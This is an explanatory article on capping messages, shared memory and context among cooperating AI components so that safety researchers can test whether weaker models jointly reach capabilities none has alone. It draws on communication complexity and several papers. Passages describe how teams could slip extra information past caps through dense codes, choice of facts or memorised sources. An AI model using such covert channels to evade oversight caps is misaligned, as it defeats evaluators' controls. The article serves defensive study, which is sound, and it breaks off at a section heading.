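# Limiting messages and context between cooperating AI components

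## What is limited and what the limits are meant to test

An important question for AI safety is whether a dangerous capability requires one highly capable AI or can come from several weaker ones that divide a task and exchange messages. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so if weaker models can do together what none of them can do alone, every member of a dangerous team could pass. Researchers can study the question on harmless tasks by limiting how much each model can see, remember and send to the others. If the team still succeeds under tight limits, the task may split into small, mostly independent pieces. If it fails, the task may need one system that works with all the information at once, though the team may also just have been badly organised.

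Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker agents with complementary skills. They cite Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from many narrow AI services than from one all-purpose agent. Their example is a group of agents that produces a financial report none of them could produce alone. A coordinating agent assigns the work, one helper searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures from the filings, another runs code to find trends, and the coordinator writes the report.

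That holds if the members' abilities are as narrow as in the story. But if the coordinator is a strong model with its own search tool and code interpreter, it could have written the report by itself, and the helpers only saved it time.

### Why a working team proves little

A component is a model instance that works on part of a shared task or, in experiments with people, one person. Many papers call it an "agent". When four components find the fault in a computer program, the transcript lists all four as participants, but one may have read everything and done all the thinking while the others agreed with it. A component that contributes almost nothing while another does nearly all the work is called a lazy agent.

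Agents in a team may all work hard without dividing the task. According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI researchers have noted that multi-agent training easily gets stuck in a state where the agents work independently. This remark is second-hand and comes without numbers. If every agent attempts the whole problem, any success comes from a single agent, and a larger team only adds more attempts.

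In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare a single agent with a chain of workers, where each worker finishes its subtask and hands the next one a message, called a relay. If relays can be any length, each worker can pass on everything it has received, seen, thought and done, so every worker starts from the same context that a single agent would have had at that point. Yu and colleagues prove that as the permitted size of a relay grows without bound, some chain of workers reproduces the output of any given single agent, provided the agent's record holds a finite amount of information at each step.

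A team whose components can exchange unlimited messages can act as a single agent. AI teams are especially prone to this because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, they may consist of copies of one model and can communicate at very high bandwidth. Experimenters limit what passes between components to rule this out, or at least make it harder.

### Factored cognition

The idea of solving problems through workers who each see very little goes back to factored cognition, a programme of the non-profit research group Ought. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term for mechanisms that break sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. It begins with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who each have 15 minutes of their own time but return their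 answers to her instantly. Each copy can delegate to 100 more copies in the same way, and so on. Ought wanted to know which tasks such a tree of workers could do and which, if any, it could not.

Ought hoped to record human deliberation as explicit actions in narrow contexts, train models to imitate those actions, and scale up by applying the learned behaviour repeatedly. This was a central part of Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment, and Ought went on to try versions of the scheme with people. But the more that workers with narrow contexts can do together, the less keeping each AI weak protects against dangerous capabilities.

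### Three things to limit

For example, a program prints invoices with the wrong totals because its price file stores amounts in cents and its totals file treats them as dollars. The program has four files of 1,000 lines each, and each of four components gets one file. Each file looks correct by itself, so no component can find the fault without information about another component's file.

A message cap is an upper limit on what one component may send to or receive from another, in bits, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Under a cap of 64 tokens, the component with the price file cannot forward the file, but it can send the sentence "prices are whole numbers of cents". Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, count a message once for every recipient and withhold any message that exceeds the cap. They also give each model call a separate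 allowance of 4,096 tokens for reasoning, so a component under their tightest cap, 64 delivered tokens, can still use thousands of tokens to reason about what to put in its message.

Shared memory is a store, such as a common document, that several components can read and write. The four components might keep a page listing which functions they have checked and what each function returns. If the page has no size limit, a component can paste its whole file there, and the message cap no longer limits what the components can share. Designers of working systems use shared memory to pass along information that components would otherwise lack. *MarkovSim* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run computer simulations, describes group chats in which all agents share one growing conversation, and other systems in which each agent handles one stage with its own context. Some of the staged systems lost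 information between stages, so their designers added a shared file to compensate. That is sensible in a working system, but in an experiment on divided work, an unlimited shared file would undo the division.

A context cap is a limit on what one component can see at once, including the task text, its own notes and the messages it has received. At roughly ten tokens a line, a 1,000-line file takes about 10,000 tokens, so a component with a context cap of 2,000 has to read even its own file in pieces and keep notes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* limits the visible part of each worker's workspace to a fixed size and lets workers use pointers, which are references to large pieces of data that a worker can pass along without opening. With pointers, workers could summarise a book without any of them seeing more than a few sentences at a time.

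An experimenter can set these limits separately. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for teams that decide legal, financial, medical and software questions, has one budget for private notes, another for messages, and a third for how much new transcript a component may read.

### Genuine and nominal decomposition

In a genuine decomposition, no component, including the one that made the plan, does enough of the work to solve the task alone. If one component does essentially all the work, the decomposition is nominal, even though it has several components.

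Even when messages are tightly limited, one component can still find a fault on its own. Suppose one component reads all four files of the invoice program and works out that the currency units are to blame. It then sends a short message asking the holder of the totals file whether line 212 divides by 100, and the holder answers yes.

Part of the trouble is that "splitting the task" can mean splitting the input, splitting the computation or splitting the planning.

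Splitting the input means giving components different information. Private evidence is information that the task requires but only one component receives, such as each file in the invoice example. Before testing a team on a problem, Park and colleagues check that a model with all the decisive facts can solve it at least once in repeated tries, and that no participant can solve it from the material it starts with. These checks ensure that communication is necessary, but they do not show that the reasoning is divided, because one component can collect everyone's facts and do all the thinking itself.

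Splitting the computation means dividing the thinking among the components. All four components could see the entire invoice program while each checks a different set of functions, which divides the work but not the evidence. To find out whether the division was needed, an experimenter needs a solo baseline, the score of one component working alone on the same task. It is essential that the experimenter state how much information and computation that component had, because the comparison is very different depending on whether it saw one file or all four, and whether it had one attempt or as many as the team had members.

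Planning is the easiest part to overlook. The planner is the component, person or program that decides how to split the task, and making a good plan can be most of the difficulty. Ought's taxonomy gives the example of workers who can leave notes or ask sub-questions, and who can use pointers. Together they could in principle run any computer program, with each worker carrying out one step of a simple universal machine and seeing only the current spot on the machine's tape. None of them needs to understand the task, but someone has to write the program. If the program finds faults in invoices in a clever way, the cleverness came from its author. The definition of genuine decomposition therefore has to cover the planner.

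Yu and colleagues hold the plan fixed by comparing a single agent with a team that follows the same sequence of subtasks from the planner. The single agent can see everything throughout, while each worker in the team sees only its own subtask and the incoming relay. Both setups have the same maximum number of steps, so a difference in scores suggests that the narrower view had an effect.

### Bits and tokens

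Researchers state message caps in tokens, while information theory uses bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the size of Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, and a 64-token message carries at most about 1,090 bits.

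The same token cap lets some models send slightly more information than others, because the maximum per token depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 200,019 for GPT-4o. At those sizes, 64 tokens can carry at most about 960 bits for Llama 2 and 1,130 bits for GPT-4o.

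Ordinary prose carries far less information, because a reader can partly predict what comes next. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model on 925 stories and recorded the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. These probabilities correspond to an average of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) of information per token, or about 236 bits in 64 tokens. Two rougher estimates are similar. Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries about 1 bit per character, which gives about 250 bits in 64 tokens at Llama 3's average of 3.94 characters of English per token. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that language models can compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, which gives about 215 bits at the same token length.

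All of these are around a fifth of the ceiling. The prose figure describes how people normally write, but components could agree on a code that carries much more information. An experimenter who wants a guarantee has to use the ceiling of 1,090.

Even the lower figure is more than some messages need. Identifying one of the 4,000 lines in the invoice program takes only 12 bits, so a component with a 64-token cap can't send its file but can easily report where the fault is.

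### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. It is the average surprise at learning the outcome, where rarer outcomes are more surprising. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing something else reduces that uncertainty, on average. If a friend always reports the toss of a fair coin correctly, her report and the toss share 1 bit. If she misreports one toss in ten, at random, they share about 0.53 bits. If she talks only about the weather, they share 0 bits, regardless of how long she talks.

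If Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin out of the other's sight, neither coin alone has any mutual information with whether the two match, since the chance of a match is 50% whether that coin lands heads or tails. If each reports "I think there is a 50% chance of a match", the reports are accurate but don't help either of them work out the answer. If Ann instead says "heads", Ben can compare that with his own coin and know whether they match. Chu and Shen use the same structure with electrical connectors, where one component has the information on which of two types a customer ordered and another has the information on which type arrived.

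Ann's "heads" is a sufficient message, meaning that it keeps everything its recipient needs from what the sender saw. Her "50%" summarizes her own opinion well but is not sufficient. Yu and colleagues measure the shortfall by subtracting the information that the message holds about the recipient's subtask from the information that the sender's full context holds about it. The result is zero exactly when the message is sufficient. They also warn that a relay in a chain may give the next worker all it needs but drop a detail that a later worker depends on, and nobody further down can recover it.

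Sufficiency concerns one message, while communication complexity concerns the whole exchange. Communication complexity is the smallest number of bits that parties holding different inputs must exchange to compute a given function. In the coin game it is one bit if only Ben has to know the answer, because Ann can tell Ben her side and he can compare it with his. The measure counts only the bits they exchange, with no limit on how long either of them thinks.

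## Theory of how much communication a divided task needs

In the coin game, Ann needed only one bit to tell Ben whether their coins matched. If each of them instead holds a record of 1,024 tosses, some questions about the two records still take one bit, but others take hundreds, however well Ann and Ben plan their conversation. An experimenter who sets a message cap needs to know which kind of question the team faces, because if the cap is too low for the question, no team can answer it reliably, no matter how capable its members are.

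### Yao's two-party model

Communication complexity goes back to Andrew Yao's *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979). In his model, two people each hold a number the other cannot see, and they take turns sending single bits to compute a function of both numbers.

Arora and Barak (2007) state the assumptions in their textbook draft, *Computational Complexity*. Both people know the function, and before they see their inputs they agree on a protocol, a set of rules for who sends what and when. The measure of a protocol is the number of bits they exchange on the pair of inputs that requires the most. Only these bits count, so both people may have unlimited computing power.

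Arora and Barak illustrate that last assumption with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no computer can solve in general. One player holds a string of bits and the other holds a program. The answer is yes if the string is all ones and the program eventually stops when it runs on that string. The players need to exchange only two bits, because the first player reports whether the string is all ones, and the second works out the answer and sends it back. The second player alone has to solve the halting problem, so a task that needs little communication can still be hard, and the players may not share the work.

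If two people each hold n bits and the answer is yes or no, they never need to exchange more than n + 1 bits, because one can send all her bits and the other can compute the answer and send it back.

According to Arora and Barak, Yao wanted a way to prove that certain tasks take parallel computers a long time. The input is spread over many processors, and one can divide the processors into two halves and ask how much information has to pass between them. The same method works for a team of AI components. If the team is divided into any two groups and each group is treated as one party, the amount of communication the two parties need is a minimum for what the components have to send between the groups.

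### Three questions about two calendars

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a calendar of 1,024 days, with a 1 on the days they work and a 0 on the others.

They might first ask whether their combined number of working days is odd or even. Ann counts her days and sends one bit, "odd" or "even", and Ben combines it with his count. Yao uses this problem, called joint parity, as his example. It takes one bit if only Ben has to know the answer and two if both do, regardless of how long the calendars are.

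Now suppose they ask whether the number of days on which they both work is odd or even. This function, the inner product modulo 2, is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ, reduced to 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd, where x is Ann's calendar and y is Ben's. Unlike with joint parity, Ann has no short summary to send, because how each of her days counts depends on whether Ben works that day. They must exchange on the order of n bits, even if they can toss coins to decide what to send and may sometimes get the answer wrong.

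The proof uses a table with a row for every calendar Ann could have and a column for every calendar Ben could have. Each cell contains +1 if the overlap is even and −1 if it is odd. Each bit Ann sends narrows down the rows, and each bit Ben sends narrows down the columns. After c bits, the conversation has singled out one of at most 2ᶜ rectangles in the table, and the final answer is the same everywhere in that rectangle. Arora and Barak show that the +1s and −1s are so well mixed that in any rectangle the surplus of one over the other is at most a fraction 2^(−n/2) of the whole table. To be right two times in three, the players need surpluses that add up to at least a third of the table. So 2ᶜ × 2^(−n/2) must be at least 1/3, which makes c at least n/2 − 1.6. For 1,024 days that is about 510 bits. Coin tosses don't help, because a protocol with coin tosses is a random choice among protocols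 without them, and at least one of those must do just as well on average over all calendars. If Ann and Ben must always be right, a different argument raises the minimum to n.

Finally, they might ask whether their calendars are identical. Without randomness, this equality question requires at least n bits. If they used fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than possible calendars, so for some two different calendars, A and B, the conversation would be the same whether both people hold A or both hold B. If Ann instead holds A and Ben holds B, each of them sees at every turn what they would have seen if the calendars matched, so they have that same conversation and wrongly conclude that the calendars are identical.

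Shared randomness greatly reduces the number of bits Ann has to send. Before they see their calendars, Ann and Ben agree on ten random sets of days, tossing a coin for each day to decide whether it goes into a set. For each set, Ann sends one bit that tells Ben whether she works an odd or even number of those days, and Ben compares this with his own count. If the calendars are identical, all ten comparisons match. If the calendars differ, each comparison has a 50% chance of revealing the difference, so the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. Ten bits are enough whether the calendars cover three years or three thousand. If Ann and Ben have no shared list, Ann has to send her random choice along with the result, but the fingerprinting technique that Arora and Barak recommend still needs only on the order of log n bits for calendars of n days.

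The difference between these two amounts of communication matters in practice for AI teams because copies of one model can get the same random list from their shared instructions. An experimenter who based a communication cap on the deterministic bound would set it far too high to make the task hard.

### When components see overlapping parts

So far each person has seen only their own input. Arora and Barak also describe a model in which each player has a list on their forehead and can see every list except their own. In one of their examples, three players have n bits each and want to know whether the number of positions where most of the three bits are ones is odd or even.

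This takes three bits. Each player counts the positions at which he sees two ones and announces whether his count is odd or even. All three players count a position with three ones, and only the player with the zero counts a position with exactly two. Each position with a majority of ones is therefore counted an odd number of times, so combining the three announcements gives the right answer.

If each player saw only his own list, the same question would be about as hard as the inner product. When the third list is all zeros, a position has a majority of ones only if the first two players both have a one there, so the question becomes the one about Ann and Ben's shared working days. For lists of 1,024 bits, the players would have to exchange more than 500 bits instead of three, just because they see different things. The communication a task needs therefore depends on how the evidence is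 handed out, and an experimenter who gives components overlapping files may make a hard task very easy.

### Looking up an entry in a table

The order in which people speak can matter just as much. In a lookup problem called INDEX, Ann holds a table of 1,024 bits, and Ben holds the position of one entry and needs to learn the bit stored there.

If Ben speaks first, he sends his number, which takes 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ann replies with the entry, which takes 1 bit, for a total of 11 bits.

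If Ann has to send a single message before she hears from Ben, the message must be at least 1,024 bits long. If it were shorter, two different tables would produce the same message. Those tables differ in at least one entry, and if Ben needs that entry, he can't tell which value is right.

Ann still has to send a long message even if Ben is allowed some mistakes. If he may be wrong one time in ten, each entry takes about 0.53 bits, as with the misreported coin tosses. Ann doesn't know which entry Ben will want, so her message has to hold that much information about every entry. If the table is random, the entries are independent and the amounts add up to 0.53 × 1,024, or about 544 bits.

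A message of 64 Llama 3 tokens can carry at most about 1,090 bits, just enough for Ann to send the whole table if she and Ben have agreed on a perfectly dense code. Ordinary prose of the same length carries about 236 bits, which is too few even with the 10% error rate. But if Ben asks first, his question and her reply each fit into a single token. A 64-token cap is therefore poorly specified for this task unless the experimenter also states who may speak, in what order and how many times.

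A chain of relays has the same one-way structure as Ann's message, because each worker sends its message without knowing what later workers will need. A similar problem arises in the theory of data streams, where an algorithm reads a long list once with a small memory. Its memory contents halfway through are in effect a relay from the first half of the list to the second.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, describes an algorithm that can be applied to counting ballots when one candidate is guaranteed to have more than half of the votes. The algorithm stores one candidate and a counter. A ballot for that candidate raises the counter by one, and a ballot for anyone else lowers it by one. Whenever the counter is at zero, the next ballot's candidate replaces the stored one. The candidate stored at the end is the winner, because there are too few other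 ballots to cancel all of the winner's. For a million ballots and 1,000 candidates, each relay needs about 10 bits for the candidate and 20 for the counter.

If a majority isn't guaranteed, the workers also have to check whether any candidate has one, and Roughgarden notes that no method with a small memory can do this in one pass. They can do it with a second pass down the chain, counting the ballots for the candidate who survived the first pass, with messages of about the same size as before. An experiment that allowed only one pass would therefore make the task look as if it needed a large shared memory.

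Requiring an exact answer can also increase the communication needed. To count exactly how many different names appear on a long list, a reader has to remember every name that has already come up. An estimate needs much less communication. The readers share a rule that gives each name a random number between 0 and 1, and they pass along only the smallest number so far. Repeated names don't change it. With k different names, the smallest number is 1/(k + 1) on average, so a smallest number near 0.001 suggests about 1,000 names. One estimate is rough, but the readers can run several rules side by side and combine the results.

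### Teams of transformers

In Yao's model, the players can compute anything instantly. Because language models have limited computing power, a message cap for a team of them has to account for what each one can work out by itself. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) presents a theory for teams of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

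The theory splits an input of N symbols equally among w components, so each holds N/w symbols. A component generates one token at a time, which it either adds to its own chain of thought or sends to one or all of the others. It can also receive only one token at a time. One component is the manager, and its last token is the team's answer. All components run the same transformer, and everything a component reads, writes and receives must fit in its context. To make proofs possible, the theory assumes an idealised transformer in which each attention head, the part that retrieves information from earlier tokens, selects exactly one position. The numbers of heads and layers stay fixed as the input grows.

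Three quantities describe the resources a protocol uses. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the previous one, and it roughly corresponds to running time. Size is the total number of steps across all components. The communication budget is the number of steps at which some component sends a message. A broadcast to 31 other components counts once, whereas Chu and Shen would count it 31 times.

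Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use three tasks to show how differently these quantities can scale. The table gives their growth rates without constant factors.

| Task | Depth | Communication budget | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | w |
| State tracking | N/w + log w | w | N |
| k-hop reasoning | k | k | wk |

In the **recall** task, the input is a list of pairs, such as names and phone numbers, and all components know which name to look for. Each searches its own share, which a transformer can do in one attention step, and the one that finds the name sends the number to the manager. Adding components lets the team search a longer list without more messages or more time. This is the INDEX problem with the query sent first. If only the manager knew the name and the others had to report before hearing it, they would have to send everything, as Ann does.

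The budget stays constant only if a component's silence means "not found". In the full proof, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues have every unsuccessful component return a token with that meaning, and if those tokens count, the budget grows with the number of components. Arora and Barak mention that students sometimes ask whether a player can communicate by saying nothing, and they answer that silence is a signal that also counts as communication.

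In **state tracking**, the team has to work out the combined effect of a sequence of operations, such as chess moves or program instructions. Parity is the simplest case, since each 1 flips the answer and each 0 leaves it unchanged. Each component works through its own share, and then the components combine their results in pairs until one result remains. For example, suppose four components split the string 11100100 into 11, 10, 01 and 00, which have parities 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first component sends its 0 to the second, which gets 1, and the third sends its 1 to the fourth, which also gets 1. The second then sends its 1 to the fourth, which gets 0, meaning "even". This is correct because the string has four 1s.

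For 1,024 bits and 32 components, each component takes 32 steps for its share and the tournament takes log₂ 32 = 5 rounds. Up to constants, the depth is about 37 steps, compared with 1,024 for a single component, and the team sends 31 messages. With 128 components, the depth falls to about 15 steps and the messages rise to 127. With 1,024 components, the team sends 1,023 messages and the depth is about 11 steps, only four fewer than with 128 components.

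This protocol is close to the best possible. Every share can change the answer, so every component has to communicate, and the budget must grow with w. Amiri and colleagues (2025) proved that a single transformer of this idealised kind needs a chain of thought about as long as the string to compute parity. A team needs at least as many steps in total, and w components can take at most w steps at once, so the depth is at least on the order of N/w.

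In **k-hop reasoning**, the components hold facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary", and the query chains k of them together, as in "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" A manager first broadcasts the innermost question, who George's friend is, and the component that holds that fact replies with the name. The manager uses the name in the next question and repeats the process until the chain ends. Ten hops take roughly ten questions and ten replies. Using 32 components instead of 2 doesn't shorten the process, because the manager can't ask for the friend's boss until it has the friend's name.

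To prove that the messages are necessary, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider a bad case in which two components hold all the relevant facts between them and each hop leads from one component to the other. An older result in communication complexity shows that composing k rearrangements of five objects requires on the order of k bits of communication if one party holds the odd-numbered rearrangements and the other holds the even-numbered ones. A token can carry on the order of log(N + k) bits, so the proof leaves a gap of that factor in the bound on depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues present the communication budget as optimal without such a gap, but the budget is also measured in tokens, so the same correction would seem to apply.

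### What a team can gain over one component

Two general results in the paper limit how much speed a team can gain on other tasks while sending few messages.

A single component can simulate any protocol at the same total size, up to a constant factor. In the proof, one transformer repeatedly writes a component's name and then the token that component would have produced, attending only to what that component would have seen. The record is about twice as long as the team's combined output, so dividing a task never saves more than a constant factor in total work. Dividing a task can also increase the total work. In k-hop reasoning, for example, all w components search their facts at every hop, and most find nothing.

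So if everything fits into one context, a team of identical transformers can gain only time. But the simulator must hold every component's share and reasoning at once, which may be far more than any real model's context can hold. It may also have to be a different transformer from the team's, with extra machinery to track whose turn it is. The proof assumes that all the components run the same network, so it does not cover teams whose members have different skills, like the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

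The other result is that a fixed amount of communication rules out any asymptotic gain in depth, meaning a gain that keeps growing with the input. If a team can solve a task with, say, five messages, however long the input is and however many components share it, then it can do so even when each component holds a single symbol. Each component then has only a fixed amount of work to do, and one transformer that sees the entire input can do all of that work in parallel in its layers. That transformer needs only a fixed number of further steps to replay the five messages, so the task was already fast for a single component.

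Parity is consistent with this. Two components can compute it in half the time with one message, but halving is only a constant factor, and the number of messages grows with the team, reaching 31 for 32 components.

These results are specific to transformers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that players with unlimited computing power would do both recall and parity in constant time, while a conventional computer would need time proportional to the length of the input for both. Recall would be harder for recurrent networks, which read an input one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size memory, but state tracking might be easier. So a message cap that is ample for one type of component could be far too low for another.

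The theory also gives a reason to prefer dividing the work to voting. If every component sees the whole string, writes a chain of thought of length on the order of log N, and votes on the string's parity, the number of voters must grow almost exponentially with the string's length for the vote to be right on every string. The tournament needs only N components for the same depth. The proof covers only exact answers, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for voters that may sometimes be wrong.

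Errors accumulate across the tournament's calls, so dividing a task into very small pieces can make it fail even when the division itself is perfect. Suppose each call to a model reports the wrong parity with probability ε, independently of the others. With M calls, the final answer is wrong if an odd number of them are wrong, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ)/2. Combining 1,024 bits two at a time takes 1,023 calls. At an error rate of 0.1% per call, the final answer is wrong about 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If each call handles 32 inputs at the same error rate, only 33 calls are needed and the final error rate falls to about 3%, though a real model would probably make more mistakes on 32 bits than on two.

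### Tests with Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these protocols on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared the protocols with a vote among eight copies of the model that each saw the whole input.

To test recall, the researchers hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a text of 10,000 to 100,000 words and asked the smaller model to find it. In the divided version, workers read pieces of the text and reported to a manager. The researchers tested every combination of 11 text lengths and 11 sentence positions ten times. On average, the voters found the sentence 94% of the time and the divided team found it 99.6% of the time. At 100,000 words, the voters found it 73% of the time and the divided team always found it.

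That supports the idea that shorter contexts make the search easier, but the evidence is weaker than 1,210 independent runs would provide. Most combinations of text and sentence scored exactly 0% or 100%, so the ten runs of each often amounted to a single trial. Length was also not the voters' only problem, since they missed the sentence in all ten runs when it came at the very beginning of the shortest text. In a separate test with lists of keys and values, voting and division did about equally well on shorter lists, and division did better only on longer ones.

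For parity, the tournament beat both voting and a simpler arrangement in which all workers report to one manager, and its lead grew with string length, up to 512 bits. On k-hop questions with 4 to 20 hops, asking one question at a time generally beat voting, especially with more hops. At four hops, voting sometimes did better, perhaps because each round of questions is another chance for a mistake.

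In all of these tests the researchers planned the decomposition and hard-coded the protocol. They decided which model would receive which share and which models would communicate and when, and they used prompts to tell each model how to do its part. They also tried several share sizes and kept the ones that worked best. The tests therefore show that Llama models can carry out a good division of labour that someone else has designed, but not that they could have found it themselves. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues left out models trained for long reasoning because those tend to follow their own strategy regardless of the prompt.

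Hard-coding also weakens one piece of evidence for the theory. The researchers report that depth, measured in tokens, rose with the number of hops, as predicted. But the protocol specifies one hop per round, so ten hops would be expected to take longer than four anyway.

These bounds describe the worst case. If one component holds all the facts for a ten-hop query, it can follow the whole chain alone and send the manager one name. How often an experiment comes close to the worst case depends on how the experimenter distributes the facts. In the largest Llama test, each worker received 20 of the 500 facts, so if the placement was random, the same worker held the next fact in a chain only about 4% of the time. With 100 facts and 20 per worker, that figure would be about 19%, and a worker allowed to follow the chain as far as possible could save a fair number of messages.

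## What a message cap shows about which component did the work

A team's success under a message cap doesn't show that its components divided the work. One component could follow a ten-hop chain alone and send the manager a single name, which would fit within any cap that allows the team to answer at all. Success under a cap supports a weaker conclusion, and an experimenter needs several other controls to establish which component did what.

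### The argument from a cap

Yu and colleagues prove that a chain of workers with no message cap can reproduce any single agent. To build the chain, they divide the single agent's record of everything it read, thought and did into one stretch per worker. Every worker runs the same model as the single agent, and the planner gives the whole task to the first worker and nothing to the others. The first worker starts where the single agent started, so it does the same things up to the first cut, then sends its entire context to the second worker. The second worker continues as the single agent did, and so on down the chain, until the last worker has the complete record and gives the single agent's answer. The relayed messages only have to be big enough to hold the fullest context in the chain.

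A single agent's work can be cut at any point and split among a chain of workers. If the cuts are evenly spaced, each worker does an equal share. If the first cut comes just before the final answer, the first worker does everything and the others pass the result along. Both chains give the same answer, so without a message cap, an experimenter can't infer anything from the team's success about how the work was divided.

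Now suppose the component with the price file from the invoice example may send only 64 tokens, or at most about 1,090 bits. Its file has 10,000 tokens. If code is about as predictable as prose, that is roughly 37,000 bits, so the message can hold at most 3% of the file. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The team needs something from the price file that no other component has.
2. The file contains far more information than the cap lets through.
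3. The team still finds the fault, in many different programs and much more often than it could by guessing.
4. So the component with the price file selected or computed what it sent.

This is a good argument, but its conclusion is modest. Selecting can be very easy, as in the recall task, where a transformer finds the right name in one attention step. We also can't infer from the argument how much the other components did, and its premises are easy to get wrong in practice.

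### A cap limits information, not thinking

Suppose Ann sees a chessboard and Ben has to announce the move. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so the position takes at most 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, plus a few for details such as whose turn it is. A move takes about 12 bits, six each for the starting and ending squares. Under a 64-token cap, Ann can send the whole position in a reasonably dense code and leave all the thinking to Ben. Under a 12-bit cap, she can't send the position, but she can work out the best move herself and send that. A cap small enough to stop her from sending the move would also stop the team from playing.

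Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, split a planner's probability of failure into V + e. V is the failure rate of the best possible decision-maker with the same reports, and e is what the actual planner adds by using those reports badly. More calculation can reduce e but not V. To reduce V, the planner needs different reports or another look at the sources. In one of their models, two service providers must offer the same time slot. If they do share a slot and the reports leave ten equally likely candidates, a planner that may check two slots can succeed at most 30% of the time, however much it calculates, because two checks and a final guess cover only three of the ten.

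A message cap raises the lowest possible V for the receiver. Experimenters can use this as a check, because a team that gets below this minimum must have received information some other way. But the cap does not affect how much the sender computes before it writes the message.

The obvious remedy is to limit each component's reasoning as well. Chu and Shen showed that such a limit can matter even when the message stays the same. They gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries and the position to look up. With identical prompts, the model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens and all 25 when limited to 32,768.

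A thinking limit doesn't always make a difference. In another of their tests, a smaller model reached its limit in 74% of calls, but doubling the limit did not change the scores of the two main protocols. So the experimenter should check the limit by giving one component all the evidence and the same limit. If that component solves the task alone, the limit is too high to force a division of labour. Tokens are also a crude measure of thinking, since a larger model does more computation per token and a strong chess model might find the move with hardly any written reasoning.

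### Evidence that nobody had to send

If all four components can read the whole invoice program, a message cap has almost no effect, because any of them can find the fault without receiving a message. The input has to be divided among the components before a cap can show which one did the work.

Giving the components different files may not be enough, because copies of one model have learned the same facts. If the price file comes from a popular open-source library, the other components may already have memorized much of it. Even if they would never produce it unprompted, the component with the file can send them the library's name and version number, and a dozen tokens then convey a thousand lines. The argument depends on the file's entropy given everything the recipient has already learned, which can be much smaller than the file's length suggests.

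Freshly generated evidence solves most of this problem. Chu and Shen fill their lookup tables at random, with half the entries set to each value, so a component that receives nothing about the table is right only half the time. Park and colleagues use real contracts, company filings and medical papers, which makes their tasks more realistic, but a model may have seen some of the documents in training. They check that no participant can decide alone, which should reveal such prior knowledge in the model used for the check. They repeated the check on representative cases with another model, but a newer model could still remember more of the documents.

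The experimenter can also withhold the evidence by running the team again on the same programs and giving a blank page to the component that had the price file. If the team still finds the faults, it never needed the file, perhaps because the task description revealed the answer. If its score drops to the level of guessing, the file mattered, and its contents must have reached the answer through that component. This test takes little effort and catches leaks that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

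### Counting everything that gets through

Chu and Shen's tables also show that a token count can be very misleading. When the sender lists each entry with its label, a table of 64 entries takes 460 tokens. At that rate, 1,024 entries would take more than 7,000 tokens, and a cap of 256 tokens would seem to keep out over 95% of the table. But if the sender writes the table in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four entries, the whole table and the query together take at most 251 tokens and fit under the cap.

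Hexadecimal carries only about four bits per token here, well below Llama 3's ceiling of 17. To rule out forwarding, an experimenter should therefore convert the cap to bits at the ceiling rate and make the private evidence many times larger than the result.

Another option is to restrict what a sender can write. In most of Chu and Shen's tests, the sender only picks which facts to send and a program copies out their values, so the sender can't invent a code for the values. The choice of facts can still carry information. There are about 7.6 million ways to pick five facts out of 64, so the choice alone could convey up to 23 bits, compared with five bits for the values themselves. Models that train together might learn to use the choice to pass extra information, though models that have never worked together probably wouldn't.

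Small messages can also add up. A component limited to 64 tokens per message can send a 10,000-token file in 157 messages. Yu and colleagues define bandwidth as the most information that any single relay can carry, which suits a chain where each worker sends one relay. But even in such a chain, the definition leaves out the planner's instructions and the final step that produces the team's answer. That step receives the full contexts of all the workers, so a team could satisfy a very tight relay cap while one component still reads everything.

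The cap closes these routes only if it covers the total over the whole run and every way information can reach a component, including instructions, shared documents and repeated attempts. Chu and Shen limit the total length of messages in each case to 64 tokens. Questions rightly count towards this total, because a question can reveal a lot about what the asker has seen.

### Replacing one component

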